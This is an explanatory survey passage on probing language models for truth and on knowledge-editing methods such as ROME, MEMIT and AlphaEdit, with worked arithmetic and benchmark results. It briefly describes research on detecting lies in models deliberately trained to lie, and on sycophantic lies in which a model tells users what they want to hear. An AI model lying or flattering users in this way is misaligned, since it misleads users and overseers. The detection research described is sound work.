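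Negation is a harder test, because adding "not" reverses the truth of a sentence and changes little else. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes for the 33-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. On a new topic, the probes were between 69% and 97% accurate. On negated scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. The probes were probably still responding to the positive statement inside the negated one, since random errors would not have pushed accuracy so far below chance.

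Levinstein and Herrmann then added the positive versions of all the test statements to the training set, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated scientific facts was still only 53–60%. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned "some other feature that correlates well with truth" in the training data. A similar doubt applies to Burns's method, because any property that belongs to exactly one of a statement and its negation would satisfy the method's condition.

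### Truth probes in larger models

Later studies found that these failures depend on the language model and the layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones for six topics. The probes failed on all six for Llama-2-7B, but worked on four for Llama-3.1-8B and on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes in layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on plain statements but labelled negated ones almost exactly backwards. Probes in the middle layers handled both. A probe's high score on the kind of statement it was trained on therefore doesn't show that the researcher chose the right layer.

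Probes can still fail when the task changes in other ways. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one task generally did not work on another, and that the directions they used had little in common. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that a probe trained on bare statements can perform poorly when the same model is in a conversation.

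*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four but missed sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them. The model therefore had both general and specialised directions for truth, and narrow training data had favoured the specialised ones. Post-training had made sycophantic lies harder to detect, since the probes carried over to them much better in base models.

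A probe trained only on cases where a model answers truthfully may also be tracking the answer the model is about to give rather than the truth, since the two match in every training example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that ordinary validation cannot distinguish these explanations because it uses the same kind of example. Only cases where the instructions call for a false answer can distinguish them. When the training set included such cases, a probe on the main model's final layer recovered the truth with an AUROC of 1.000, though on a single task and with more training data.

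A probe also has to outperform the simpler method of asking the model. Anthropic tested lie detection on models that it had trained to lie. Asking a model to classify its own statements as truthful or not gave an average AUROC of 0.82. Anthropic's best method reached 0.88 and also relied on asking, but used a model with extra training in honesty. So for current models, a method that uses the activations will not necessarily detect lies better than a well-chosen question.

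### Right answers that a model never writes

Classifying a statement as false does not require knowing the right answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore tested whether a probe could rank the possible answers to a single question. They measured knowledge of a question as

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

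The score for each answer can come from the model's output, as with the probability of writing the answer or P(True), or from a linear probe on the model's activations. If the probe gives a higher $K$ than every output-based score, the model has what the researchers call hidden knowledge.

They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, gave these scores:

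| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model would usually answer "BMW", but the probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones. Across all the models and questions, $K$ was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best outside score. This gap is relative, so a $K$ of 0.5 with the outside score would correspond to 0.7 with the probe. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best outside score, so the models could recognise some answers they were unlikely to write.

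In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not written it once in 1,000 attempts. The probe's correct training examples were the models' own top answers, and its wrong ones were sampled at high temperature. This makes the result harder to dismiss, because a probe that only favoured likely answers would have given a low rank to answers the model had not written. The result fits Calderon and colleagues' later finding that whether a model can state a fact depends on the context.

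The probe was trained on labelled answers to other questions about the same four relations, and the outside scores were not, so some of the gap may reflect that training. The practical gain was also small. Taking each model's most probable token at every step gave the right answer 21.2% of the time, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, the figure would have been 32.0%. Gekhman and colleagues did not test larger models or let the models reason before answering.

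### Familiar names

Before it answers, a model may also register whether it knows about the subject. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to find features in Google's Gemma 2 models that were active for the names of films, cities, songs and athletes the model knew about, and others that were active for unfamiliar names. Strengthening the "unknown" features made the model decline questions about subjects it knew, while strengthening the "known" features made it invent details about subjects it didn't know.

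The 2025 Anthropic research that found Claude planning its rhymes also traced how an internal signal of whether the model knows an answer affects refusals. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress them, which lets the model answer. When a user asks about an unfamiliar name, the default features stay active and the model declines.

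This arrangement can fail because a model can recognise a name without having learned the fact in question. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, and the model named a famous paper that he had not written. Li found that models have often learned the name of a place or institution but not when it was founded, so there are many opportunities for this kind of error. The tracing covered a small number of prompts and did not measure what share of hallucinations begins this way.

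### Steering

Strengthening a feature by hand is a form of steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs:

$$a'=a+\alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the chosen direction and $\alpha$ the strength. If $v$ is a probe's own weight vector $w$, the addition raises the probe's sum by $\alpha$ times the squared length of $w$ for every statement, so the probe's output always rises. The model's answer changes only if later layers use that direction. Steering, like causal tracing, can therefore test whether the model relies on the information a probe has found.

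*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) applied this to truthfulness. The researchers used probes to choose a few attention heads, then moved those heads' outputs in the direction associated with true answers. This raised the truthfulness score of Alpaca, a model based on LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The weights did not change, so the model must already have contained information that supported many of the better answers.

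Stronger steering made answers more truthful but less helpful, which is possible because TruthfulQA counts declining to comment as truthful. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names likewise suppresses good answers along with invented ones. Pushing the activations too far from their usual range can also damage the text itself.

Steering adds the same vector for every question while it is switched on. It can make a model more cautious, or more likely to give an answer it has already learned, but it cannot supply a date of birth that the model never learned. It is also a poor way to correct a single wrong date, because the vector also affects answers about other people.

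## How is a single fact changed in a trained model?

Knowledge editing, unlike steering, is meant to change a trained model's answer to a particular factual question while leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged. Most methods do this by changing a small part of the weights, while others leave the weights alone and add a separate component.

### Three measures of an edit

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019 that still favours Theresa May as Britain's prime minister after Boris Johnson has replaced her. After a good edit, the model answers "Boris Johnson" to the question "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", which researchers call efficacy or reliability. It should also give that answer to "Who is the UK PM?", which is called generalisation. Its answer about which team Messi plays for should stay the same, which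 is called locality or specificity.

Researchers often combine the scores for efficacy, generalisation and locality in a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. They do this because a model that answered "Boris Johnson" to everything would have perfect efficacy and generalisation, and an unedited model has perfect locality.

Most published scores come from two test sets, zsRE and CounterFact. In zsRE, the new answers are real facts, and an edit succeeds if the new answer becomes the model's top prediction. zsRE also tests locality, meaning whether the edit left other facts unchanged, with a question about an unrelated fact. Meng and colleagues found this locality test insensitive, because an edit is most likely to damage facts about similar subjects. They built CounterFact from 21,919 false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. A model gives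 these statements a low probability before the edit, so a high probability afterwards must come from the edit.

In CounterFact, an edit is effective if the new answer becomes more probable than the true one. The benchmark tests locality on other subjects with the same true answer. For example, after an edit that changes one physicist's field to medicine, "physics" should still be more probable than "medicine" for another physicist. Because each score compares two answers, a model that had lost all its knowledge would score about 50%. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) object in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that this locality check misses damage that does not favour the new answer.

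### The arithmetic of one edit

The two-fact memory shows how an edit can disturb other facts. Its matrix $W$ returned $(1,0)$, or "Paris", for Adolphe Adam's key $k_1=(1,0)$, and $(0,1)$, or "Florence", for Francesco Bartolomeo Conti's key $k_2=(0.6,0.8)$. Suppose someone wants it to return "Florence" for Adam too. His look-up then has to change by $(0,1)-(1,0)=(-1,1)$. Adding a rank-one matrix, which is the product of one column and one row, can do this:

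$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v-Wk)\,d^{\top}}{d^{\top}k}$$

Here $k$ is the subject's key, $v$ is the new value, and $d$ is a direction that the editor chooses. The edited subject gets exactly $v$ for any $d$ with $d^{\top}k \neq 0$. Another subject, with key $k'$, shifts by $d^{\top}k'/d^{\top}k$ times the same change, so the choice of $d$ determines the edit's locality.

The simplest choice is the subject's own key, $d=k$, as in the formula that Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give for a single edit. For Adam, this produces

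$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.75\\1&1.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat Wk_1=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat Wk_2=\begin{pmatrix}-0.6\\1.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Adam's look-up now gives the intended result, but Conti's has also shifted by 0.6 of the change because their keys overlap by 0.6. Conti's top answer is still "Florence" only because the edit moved his look-up towards "Florence". For a composer with the same overlap whose correct value was "Paris", the look-up would have moved from $(1,0)$ to $(0.4,0.6)$, and his top answer would have changed to "Florence". Repairing Conti's look-up with a second edit of the same kind would move Adam's to $(0.36,0.64)$, so successive edits can partly undo each other.

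The editor can avoid the damage by choosing $d=(0.8,-0.6)$, which is perpendicular to Conti's key. The result is

$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat Wk_1=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat Wk_2=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both look-ups are now exactly right. The weights had to change by 25% more than in the simplest edit, and this extra change grows as two keys overlap more.

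### ROME

Meng and colleagues introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in 2022, along with causal tracing. ROME applies this arithmetic to the second weight matrix of one feed-forward layer. To make a model state that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, ROME takes four steps.

The first is to choose the layer. Causal tracing had pointed to the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. When the researchers tried different layers and tokens in GPT-2 XL, edits generalised best at that token, with a peak at the 18th layer. (As Hase and colleagues later found, many other layers work about as well.)

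Second, ROME computes the key from the neuron activations at the last token of "Pierre Curie". The preceding words affect them slightly, so ROME averages the activations over 50 short random texts that end with the name.

The third step is to find the value, a vector that will make the model answer "medicine". ROME replaces the layer's output at the end of the name with a trial vector, measures the loss on "medicine", and adjusts the vector to reduce that loss. The weights stay fixed during this search. A second term in the loss penalises changes in what the model predicts after "Pierre Curie is a", which helps preserve what else the model represents about him.

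The last step inserts the new pair into the weights:

$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},\qquad C=KK^{\top}$$

$W$ and $\hat W$ are the matrix before and after the edit, $k_*$ is the key, and $v_*$ is the value from the search. The columns of $K$ are the keys of other facts, and the researchers estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. The update uses the earlier formula with $d=C^{-1}k_*$, which turns it away from directions that other keys use heavily. If $K$ contains the keys of Adam and Conti, $C^{-1}k_1$ is $(1,-0.75)$, which has the same direction as $(0.8,-0.6)$, so ROME would leave Conti's look-up intact. A real layer has more keys to preserve than neurons, and no direction avoids them all. ROME's choice then minimizes the total squared disturbance.

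The original test covered 7,500 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, each made separately. The table gives the results in percent. MEND is an editor network, and constrained fine-tuning limits how much each weight can change.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
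| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Every method changed the answer to the edited prompt, but only ROME also did well on rephrasings and neighbouring subjects. These results are based on which of two answers was more probable, not by how much. ROME gave the new answer an average lead of 98 percentage points on the edited prompt but only 63 on rephrasings.

The models' longer texts showed the same pattern. After the edit about Curie, text from the model edited with MEND also placed the physicist Robert Millikan in medicine, while text from the model edited with ROME left his field unchanged and described Curie as the inventor of the first vaccine. Fifteen volunteers judged ROME's texts to be more consistent with the inserted facts than those from constrained fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

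Meng and colleagues intended ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts. It changes one fact at a time, and only in one direction. A question that starts from Seattle's iconic landmark needs a separate edit from one that starts from the Space Needle, as expected from the one-way look-up behind the reversal curse.

### Thousands of edits at once

A company updating a model would probably have many facts to change. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extends ROME to edit many facts at once. Its method, MEMIT, computes one update for the whole batch and spreads it over several layers.

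For each layer, MEMIT puts the new keys side by side in a matrix $K_1$ and the new values in $M_1$. The update is

$$\Delta=RK_1^{\top}\,(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1},\qquad R=M_1-WK_1$$

$R$ contains the change that each new look-up needs. $C_0$ corresponds to ROME's $C$, multiplied by a number that sets how much weight the old facts get. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference between the two methods is that ROME requires the new look-up to be exact, whereas MEMIT allows a small error in the new facts because it minimises the squared errors of new and old facts together.

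In GPT-J, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it first finds a vector that would make the model produce the new answer if it replaced the layer 8 activations at the end of the subject's name. The edits must close the gap between the current vector and this new one. MEMIT first gives layer 3 an update meant to close a sixth of the gap. It then recomputes the activations, since changing one layer affects those above it, and has layer 4 close a fifth of what remains. This continues until layer 8 closes the rest. Each layer therefore contributes about the same amount, and none needs a large change.

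Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT with 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, all present in the model together. The scores are again percentages.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

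MEND's high locality is misleading because its edits had almost no effect. ROME's scores were at chance level, and its performance had begun to decline at 32 edits. Fine-tuning scored fairly well on efficacy, but the model could no longer write coherent text.

MEMIT also added 10,000 true facts from zsRE. The model's top prediction was the intended answer 26.4% of the time before editing and 96.7% after. On rephrased prompts, the edited model's rate was 89.7%. The 10,000 CounterFact edits took about seven and a half hours, or under three seconds each.

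### Protecting other facts

MEMIT weighs new facts against old ones, so a large enough set of edits can still wear down the old ones. AlphaEdit, the method of Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, restricts the update to directions that the protected keys don't use. In the two-fact memory, this means allowing only the direction $(0.8,-0.6)$. For a real layer, Fang and colleagues collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and calculate a projection matrix $P$, which removes from any update the part that would affect those keys. Since $PK_0=0$,

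$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0$$

The protected look-ups therefore stay the same however large $\Delta$ is. AlphaEdit can then fit $\Delta$ to the new facts, with one further term that discourages large changes and another that preserves the facts added by earlier edits.

The proof requires directions that the protected keys do not use, but almost no such directions exist in practice. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the keys use it, is at most 0.01. This makes the protection approximate. The protection also applies only to facts whose keys resemble those in the sample.

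Free directions can also run out. Suppose the two-neuron memory has to preserve its answer for a third composer, whose key is $(0.8,0.6)$, as well as Conti's. A direction $(x,y)$ that affects neither must satisfy

$$0.6x+0.8y=0,\qquad 0.8x+0.6y=0$$

The only solution is $(0,0)$. Two independent keys span both dimensions, so AlphaEdit can't change Adam's fact. The other methods can, but they disturb the look-ups for the other two composers. The table shows how much of Adam's intended change reaches each look-up. A negative number means a shift in the opposite direction.

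| Rule | Adam | Conti | Third composer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest edit, $d=k$ | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| ROME | 100% | −17% | 22% |
| MEMIT's formula, equal weights | 93% | −16% | 21% |
| AlphaEdit | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit each minimise a weighted sum of the error on new facts and the disturbance to old ones. ROME puts unlimited weight on the new facts, AlphaEdit puts unlimited weight on the old ones, and MEMIT lies between them.

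Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves AlphaEdit much more room. Fang and colleagues tested it by making 2,000 CounterFact edits to the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3, in batches of 100, each applied to the already edited model. Efficacy was 98.9%, generalisation 94.2% and locality 67.9%. MEMIT scored 65.7%, 64.7% and 51.6% in the same test. The unedited model's locality was 89.5%, so AlphaEdit's edits still damaged neighbouring facts despite the projection. Suresh and Hariharan closely reproduced AlphaEdit's three scores, but after 5,000 edits all three were near 50% in each of the four models they tested.

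Editing facts in sequence is part of the difficulty, because MEMIT's formula for a new batch doesn't account for earlier batches and can overwrite them. Liu and colleagues derived an update rule for facts that arrive one at a time. It keeps a running total of the keys edited so far and uses it to correct each update. Apart from rounding errors, the final weights are the same as if all the edits had been made in one batch. This matters because, in their tests on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, batch editing still worked with 10,000 facts, while sequential MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000.

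### Fine-tuning and editor networks

Plain fine-tuning trains the model a little further on the corrected statement, using the usual next-token loss. A single example doesn't show which other answers should change. In the ROME comparison, unconstrained fine-tuning also changed answers about neighbouring subjects. Limiting the size of the weight changes preserved more of those answers, but the model then often failed to give the new answer when the prompt was rephrased.

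MEND, a method by Mitchell and colleagues, trains a second network, the editor, to improve the fine-tuning update. Fine-tuning starts from the gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight should move. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the gradient has 100 million entries, too many for an editor network to handle. But the gradient for a single token is a rank-one matrix, the product of two vectors (the layer's input and an error signal) that together contain only 20,000 numbers. The editor takes these two vectors and returns altered versions, and their product becomes the update.

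To train the editor, the researchers use example edits that come with a rephrased question and an unrelated one. After each trial edit, the training loss is

$$L=c\,L_{\text{e}}+L_{\text{loc}}$$

$L_{\text{e}}$ is the edited model's loss on the correct answer to the rephrased question. $L_{\text{loc}}$ measures how much its predictions for the unrelated question have changed, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. This loss therefore trains the editor directly for generalisation and locality. Training it takes less than a day on one graphics processor, even for models with more than 10 billion parameters, and each later edit takes a single step.

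However, the editor is trained to edit one particular set of weights, and *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) points out that it works less well as successive edits move the model away from them. A successor called MALMEN can edit thousands of facts at once. *PropMEND* (2025) changes the training losses, with the aim of making a new fact carry over to related knowledge.

### Edits outside the original weights

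Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and store corrections in a separate memory. SERAC, introduced in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), saves each edit and uses a classifier to predict whether a new question falls within the scope of a saved edit. If it does, a small separate model answers using the question and that edit. Otherwise, the original model answers. Locality therefore depends on the classifier, which is trained on examples of questions that an edit should and should not affect.

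GRACE makes the same kind of choice inside the network. It keeps a codebook of activations, each paired with a replacement. When the activations at a chosen layer are close enough to a stored entry, GRACE substitutes that entry's replacement. WISE copies part of a feed-forward layer and edits only the copy. For each question, the activations determine whether the calculation goes through the original or the copy.

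The new fact can also go in the prompt. IKE, for example, puts the correction before the question, along with examples of how to apply such corrections, and attention carries the information to the answer. This needs no training or access to the weights. However, the edit lasts only as long as the text is in the prompt, and it works only if the model uses that text instead of the old answer, which is still in its weights.

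## Do changed facts hold, and can facts be removed?

Most published scores for editing methods come from the methods' own developers, who check the edited sentence, a few rephrasings and some other facts. Since 2023, other researchers have set harder tests of whether edited models can draw conclusions from a new fact, write a whole answer without help, and retain the fact after many further edits.

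### Consequences of an edit

If someone edits a model to name Rishi Sunak instead of Boris Johnson as British prime minister, its answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) builds questions like this from chains of two to four Wikidata facts. In one case, the edits changed the creator of the film *WALL-E* from Andrew Stanton to James Watt and moved the headquarters of Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The question asked where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. The right answer was Emeryville, the home of Pixar, before the edits and Beijing after them.

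The researchers kept only chains in which GPT-J could state every original fact. They asked about each chain in three wordings and counted the chain as a success if at least one answer was right. The table gives the results in percent. In the last column, the prompt encouraged the model to write out its steps.

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chain questions right | Right, with steps written out |
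|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

The unedited model missed most of the questions even though it had stored every fact, so editing doesn't cause all of these failures. But the way ROME works suggests a reason for the fall from 40.5% to about 7%. ROME stores a new fact under the last token of the subject's name, and the question about *WALL-E* doesn't mention the University of Glasgow. When the model writes out its steps, the name can appear in the text, which gives the edited layer the key to retrieve the new fact.

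*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested more kinds of consequence with 5,000 edits. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Prince should then be Carminowe's sibling, and the new fact should hold when Prince is called "Prince Roger Nelson" or "the founder of Paisley Park Records". Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sister, and his mother should stay the same. The three editing methods tested usually changed the fact itself but did poorly on most of these checks. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked best but still left many errors.

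### Writing the whole answer

Edited models also do worse when they have to write an ordinary answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions from three standard sets, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and edited models to correct the answers they had got wrong. In earlier tests, such edits had a success rate of about 96%. In this one, the average for Llama-2-7b-chat over six methods was 38.5%, ranging from 1.2% for GRACE to 61.1% for a form of fine-tuning.

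The harder questions explain little of this gap. On CounterFact, the success rate also fell, from 96.5% to 55.7% on average, when the researchers changed only the way they tested the models. Most editing studies use teacher forcing, in which the program feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether the model predicts each next token. Suppose the correct answer has three tokens and the model gets the first one wrong. The program then supplies the correct first token, and the model may predict the other two from there. If it does, it scores 67% for an answer it would not have written on its own.

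Yang and colleagues changed the test conditions for Llama-3-8b one at a time. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the figures are success rates in percent.

| Change to the test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
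| The model continues from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| A language model judges the answer as a whole | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| The answer runs to a natural stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

GRACE applies a correction only when the activations are close to a saved entry, and a few words of instruction before the question probably move the activations out of range. The last row shows a different problem. The usual test cuts the model's answer off at the length of the correct one. Without the cut, one model answered "April 1st" and then added that this day "ends at noon on April 2nd", and another repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" several times. The repeated name is still the correct answer to who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, so part of the last drop reflects poorly formed answers more than missing knowledge.

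The way edits are scored can move a method from first place to last. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) compared four ways of adding new facts to GPT-J, 16 at a time. MEMIT came first on CounterFact, at 86.6%, when the test asked whether the new answer was more probable than the old one. It came last, at 31.2%, when each token of the new answer had to be the model's top prediction, and third, at 46.2%, when a program searched the model's text for the answer.

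Searching the text for the expected answer can also mark a wrong response as correct. Given "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", one edited model described the politician's career in the Italian parliament and later mentioned that he was born in Rome. The program searched for "Rome" and counted this as correct.

### "Is not English"

An edited model may produce the new answer without storing it as a fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with nine editing methods, two models and four datasets. In one example, an edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should then continue "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but should not continue "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

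After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the edited models gave the new answer to 96–98% of ordinary prompts, but also to 67–77% of negated ones. Models edited instead with negated statements ("is not English") still gave the edited answer to 76–86% of ordinary prompts.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that link a name to an answer and ignore the words between them. The location of the edit offers a simpler explanation. These methods write the new value at the last token of the subject's name. The words "is" and "is not" come later and cannot affect the vector at that token, so the model retrieves the same edited value for both sentences, and the rest of the network has to apply the "not". An unedited model may have the same difficulty with its original facts, so the scores would be easier to interpret alongside a count of how often the unedited model writes "French"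 after "is not".

The result also varies widely between datasets. On Wiki-Counterfact, the same methods gave the edited answer to only 4–8% of negated prompts, though they also succeeded less often on ordinary prompts (65–78%). The paper's statement that every method collapses on every dataset is therefore too strong.

Its second test, which is harder to dismiss, required edited models to classify full statements of the new facts, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English", as true or false. After MEMIT's edits, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the new answer to 93.4% of the CounterFact prompts but classified only 37.3% of the same facts as true. The other eight methods scored between 27% and 36%, while random guessing would give 50%. The edited models mostly rejected statements that they would have completed the same way, apparently because the old facts still guided their judgements.

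### Measuring what else changed

Locality scores have their own weaknesses. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu and colleagues tested an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 of the questions that the zsRE benchmark uses to detect damage to other facts. Only about 33% of the model's answers agreed with the dataset's. For the rest, the benchmark checks whether editing preserved an answer that the model did not give before editing.

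Teacher forcing, in which a program supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer, makes the score even less informative. Once the program has supplied "Massachusetts", a model can predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. The model predicted 40.6% of the answer tokens correctly on questions where it agreed with the dataset, and 37.6% where it did not.

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the edited model with its former self instead of with a list of answers. A standard measure for this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If $p$ gives the probabilities before the edit and $p'$ those after it,

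$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{p'_i}$$

Suppose a model gives "Paris" 51% and "London" 49% on a question unrelated to an edit, and the edit swaps the two figures. The top answer changes, so an accuracy score counts this as damage, but the divergence between the old and new probabilities is only 0.0008. If the edit instead lowers "Paris" from 95% to 55% and raises "London" from 5% to 45%, the top answer stays the same and the accuracy score doesn't change. Yet the divergence is 0.41, about 500 times larger, and one more edit of that size could make "London" the top answer.

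### Why long series of edits do damage

Small shifts of this kind add up. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 corrections to each model, one after another, and then tested all the corrections. Fine-tuning gave the right answer in 40.5% of cases on average, but the other five methods averaged about 3%. ROME and MEMIT were close to zero. GRACE left all unrelated answers intact, but only about 2% of its corrections worked.

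Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, found similar failures when they ran series of 839 to 1,301 edits on three models. On the two Llama models, ROME, MEMIT and MEND lost almost all their effect on CounterFact. AlphaEdit kept much more of its effect. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it produced 98% of the new answers, but its locality was 33%. On Qwen3-8B, by contrast, ROME still produced about 98% of the new answers, though with locality of 20% or less. The researchers were promoting a rival method, so their results call for some caution, but the failures of ROME, MEMIT and MEND match what Yang and colleagues had found independently.

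Part of the damage comes from edits overwriting one another. Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 corrections to Llama-3-8b in five batches of 20, retesting the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch initially worked well, but its performance fell sharply as others followed. Later batches also worked less well when first applied.

The other cause is growth in the weights themselves. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues derived limits on how large an edited weight matrix $W_t$ can become after $t$ edits. For methods that ignore earlier edits, for those that take them into account, and for the researchers' own update rule, which reproduces the result of making all the edits in one batch, the limits are

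$$\|W_t\|\le\|W_0\|+\frac{C_r}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\,t$$

$$\|W_t\|\le\|W_0\|+\frac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}(1+\log t)$$

$$\|W_t\|\le\|W_0\|+\frac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}$$

The double bars denote the overall size of a matrix. $C_r$ is the largest change needed for any look-up, and $C_k$ is the largest key. $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\alpha$ describe how thoroughly the keys cover all directions.

The three rates follow from how each method scales a new edit. A method that does not account for earlier edits makes every edit at full strength, so its worst-case limit grows in proportion to $t$. A method that keeps a record divides each new change by a total that includes all earlier keys. By the $t$-th edit this total is roughly $t$ times as large, so the change is about $1/t$ as big, and the sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1t$ grows like the logarithm of $t$. After 10,000 edits, the first limit has grown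 by 10,000 of its units and the second by about 10, while the third has not changed.

These are worst cases, and they assume that keys and required changes stay below a fixed size. This assumption fails near collapse, because a badly altered network computes larger activations, which require larger edits. In one experiment in the paper, a version of MEMIT that accounts for earlier edits was stable until about 6,000 edits. The weights then grew dramatically, and the model became worse at classifying the sentiment of sentences as its editing scores fell.

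The batch-equivalent rule avoided this collapse. After 10,000 single CounterFact edits, Qwen3-8B still gave 91.3% of the new answers. It also kept its general abilities, scoring 70.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits. However, only 8.8% of its answers about neighbouring facts passed the locality test. That figure was already down to 11.3% after 1,000 edits, so most of the harm came early in the series.

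### What newer methods gain

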